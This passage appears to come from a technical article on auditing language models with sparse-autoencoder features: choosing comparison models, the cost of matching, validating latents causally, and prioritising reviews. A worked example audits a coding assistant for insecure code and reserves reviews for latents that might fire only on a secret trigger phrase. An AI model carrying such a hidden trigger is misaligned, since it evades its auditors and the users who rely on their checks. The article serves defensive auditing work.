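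### Substitutes for a second run

The obvious substitutes are earlier checkpoints of the same model, sibling models fine-tuned from the same base, and other developers' models. They differ greatly in how independent they are of the audited model.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much independence networks lose when they share part of their training. They trained small character-level language models partway, then continued from the same point several times with the remaining data in different orders. They compared how much these branches disagreed in their predictions with how much fully separate runs did. If $b/T$ is the fraction of training that the branches share, then

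$$\text{share of disagreement lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Sharing the first eighth of training removes about 34% of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. By extrapolation, sharing the first 90% would remove about 82%. Training only a small adapter on a frozen model reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four, compared with continuing to train all the weights.

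These figures are for predictions, so the loss of independence for features could be larger or smaller. They are still a good reason not to count five models fine-tuned from one base as five independent sources of evidence.

| Comparison model | What it has in common with the audited model | What it is most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Seed, data and all training up to that point | Finding what later training changed |
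| Sibling from the same base | All of pretraining | Separating the effects of different fine-tuning |
| Rerun from a new seed | Data, architecture and training method | Finding features that depend on the seed |
| Another developer's model | Often much of the same public text, and sometimes the same architecture | Testing whether a feature is widespread |

The least independent models are often the best for finding differences, because a difference between them has fewer possible causes. If a feature is missing from last month's checkpoint, there are few explanations besides a month of training or an error in the SAE. If it is missing from another company's model, the cause could be the data, the architecture, the seed, the SAE or the matching method. Matches are more informative when the models are more independent. A match in another developer's model is fairly good evidence that other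 training runs would produce the feature, though shared data limits how strong that evidence can be. A match in an earlier checkpoint is almost no evidence of this.

It would make sense for the auditor to use at least one closely related model and one distantly related one. The auditor should also check whether models that seem unrelated share an origin, since one company's model may be built on another's.

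### What matching costs

For neurons, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of pairs. Comparing every neuron in GPT2-medium with every neuron in another copy takes about 9.7 billion correlations, each over millions of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only adjacent layers in larger models, since the best matches usually lie at similar depths. In a model with 24 equal layers, comparing each neuron only with those in the same layer and the two neighbouring layers would cut the work about eightfold. A rotated baseline for the third step roughly doubles the number of correlations, but it is worth the extra computation because it shows which matches exceed chance.

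Matching SAE latents takes little time. Li matched two dictionaries of 6,144 latents in a median of 1.7 seconds on an Apple M4 processor. Training the dictionaries takes far longer. An auditor needs one dictionary for each comparison model, and a second one for the audited model to see how much of the disagreement comes from the SAEs.

An auditor may be able to skip some of that training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used six statistics from a single SAE to predict which of its latents would reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds. Given a random latent that reappeared in every other SAE and one that reappeared in none, their classifier ranked the first as more likely to reappear 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone.

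The best single predictor of whether a latent reappeared was how crowded its surroundings were, measured by its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, which Lim and colleagues had not expected. Matched latents were active on much the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for second-best matches. This suggests that latents in crowded regions were not simply finding some neighbour to match.

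A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one fitted on Pythia-410M itself. On GPT-2, it ranked 77% of pairs correctly when the researchers first rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but 41%, worse than guessing, when they didn't. The method could help an auditor set aside features that are likely accidents of SAE training. It can't replace comparison with a second network, because it predicts agreement between dictionaries trained on the same network.

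### Checking what matched features do

Li suggests that an auditor run the full output test only on pairs where two predictions of its result disagree. One prediction uses the latents' directions, and the other uses what the latents add at the edited layer. At DINOv2 layer 6, 37 of 2,560 pairs would need the full test. By Li's timings, this would reduce the extra computation from about 46 minutes to about one minute.

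Across the three settings, 13 to 27 of the predictions accepted without a test were still wrong. Wrongly rejecting a match only leads to an unnecessary review, but an auditor who wrongly accepts one applies a conclusion about one model to another where it is false. The full test is therefore worth running on any feature that seems connected to harmful behaviour, even when both predictions agree.

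Matching features to latents by direction alone can badly mislead an auditor. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal trained SAEs on a tiny artificial network that represented 22 known features well. He matched each feature with the latent whose decoder direction was most similar, then presented the feature alone and checked whether the latent became active. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never became active. Bal calls these latents candidates for acting on noise, because anyone relying on them would be responding to something other than the feature.

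The 77% is close to a worst case. Few of the matches in the poor SAE had a cosine above 0.90, the paper's usual requirement. When Bal retrained the SAE under stricter control of the arithmetic, 18 matches met that requirement, and 3 of them were inactive. Both runs of a well-trained SAE had 2 inactive matches out of 22. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, 1 of 7 matches was inactive, but Bal had to estimate the features' directions from example prompts and accept cosines as low as 0.5.

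Good training doesn't remove the problem, because some of the inactive latents had nearly perfect matches, with cosines above 0.999. If an SAE uses a single latent for two features that point in opposite directions, the latent activates for only one of them, because it can't take negative values. A comparison that ignores the sign of the cosine still matches the latent to both.

Such a latent is useless for detecting the second feature but works well for changing its output. Ablating the latent does nothing because it is already at zero, but forcing it to a negative value moved the second feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Bal found five such cases. The reverse happened with the GPT-2 name features when the prompts were reworded, so an auditor should test each feature for its intended use.

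The tests also differ in cost:

| Test | Cost according to Bal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare decoder directions | Lowest | The latent may never be active when the feature is present |
| Check whether the latent is active | Near zero | It may also be active for many other things |
| Ablate the latent | Moderate | Forcing it on may have a different effect |
| Force the latent on | Moderate | It may fail as a detector |

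Bal advises using SAE signals only to route cases to closer review, alongside filters on the model's outputs. An automated system should not act on a feature's activation, or its absence, alone. He also recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, because retraining changed his own results. The same advice seems right for agreement, so an auditor could move a feature up or down the list because it appears in four other models, but that would be a poor reason to approve the audited model.

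Repeating the tests is easier if the auditor records what a feature does as well as its number in one dictionary. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) looks for latents with the same role in four dictionaries, each with its own numbering. The main role passed every control in three of them, and an auxiliary role in only one. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports that a measure of causal localization was stable across network seeds even though individual latents differed between dictionaries.

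### Dividing time between the lists

Reviewing a shared feature may save work on later models. Suppose a developer will release four more models after this one, and a conclusion about a shared feature carries over to each with probability $c$. One review then covers the feature in $1+4c$ models on average, compared with one model for a model-specific feature.

In Li's output test, the share of matched latents whose effects carried over ranged from 12% to 70%:

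$$1+4(0.12) = 1.48, \qquad 1+4(0.70) = 3.8$$

Let $p_{\text{shared}}$ and $p_{\text{specific}}$ be the chances that a review of each kind of feature finds something that matters. If reviews take equally long and findings are equally serious, the model-specific feature should come first when

$$\frac{p_{\text{specific}}}{p_{\text{shared}}} > 1+4c$$

The carry-over rates come from dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same vision model. Rates between separately trained networks may be lower, which would favour model-specific features. But the measured rates include latents with poor matches, which an auditor wouldn't put on the shared list. Among pairs with both cosines above 0.7, 59% passed even at DINOv2 layer 6, and using that rate would raise the lower factor from 1.48 to about 3.4.

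The factor also depends on the purpose of the audit. If the only question is whether to release the current model, work saved on later models doesn't count, so the factor is 1. The auditor should then read the features most likely to reveal a problem.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a coding assistant tends to write insecure code. The auditor compares the assistant with its base model and a coding model from another developer by training SAEs, matching the latents and subtracting a chance baseline. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder could supply more model-specific candidates. The auditor then ablates the candidates on a set of programming tasks and keeps those whose ablation changes how often the code is insecure, which leaves 300 shared and 300 model-specific features.

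The auditor has time for 350 reviews and first sets aside 50 for model-specific latents that were never active on the programming tasks, since one of them might activate on a secret phrase.

Earlier audits suggest that 1% of shared candidates and 2.5% of model-specific ones turn out to matter. The ratio is 2.5, which lies between the two factors:

| How the auditor spends the other 300 reviews | Expected findings in this model | Expected findings over five models at 12% carry-over | Expected findings over five models at 70% carry-over |
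|---|---|---|---|
| All on shared features | 3 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| All on model-specific features | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The model-specific features come first if the audit is meant to inform a decision about this release. If a developer wants to build a library of reviewed features, the best order depends on the carry-over rate, which is worth measuring on a few dozen features before committing to 300 reviews.

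If the auditor reviews the 300 shared features, the next audit can begin by testing their matches in the new model. If 70% of the old conclusions carry over, about 210 would still hold and 90 features would need a new review. If only 12% carry over, 264 features would need a new review, and the library would have saved very little work.
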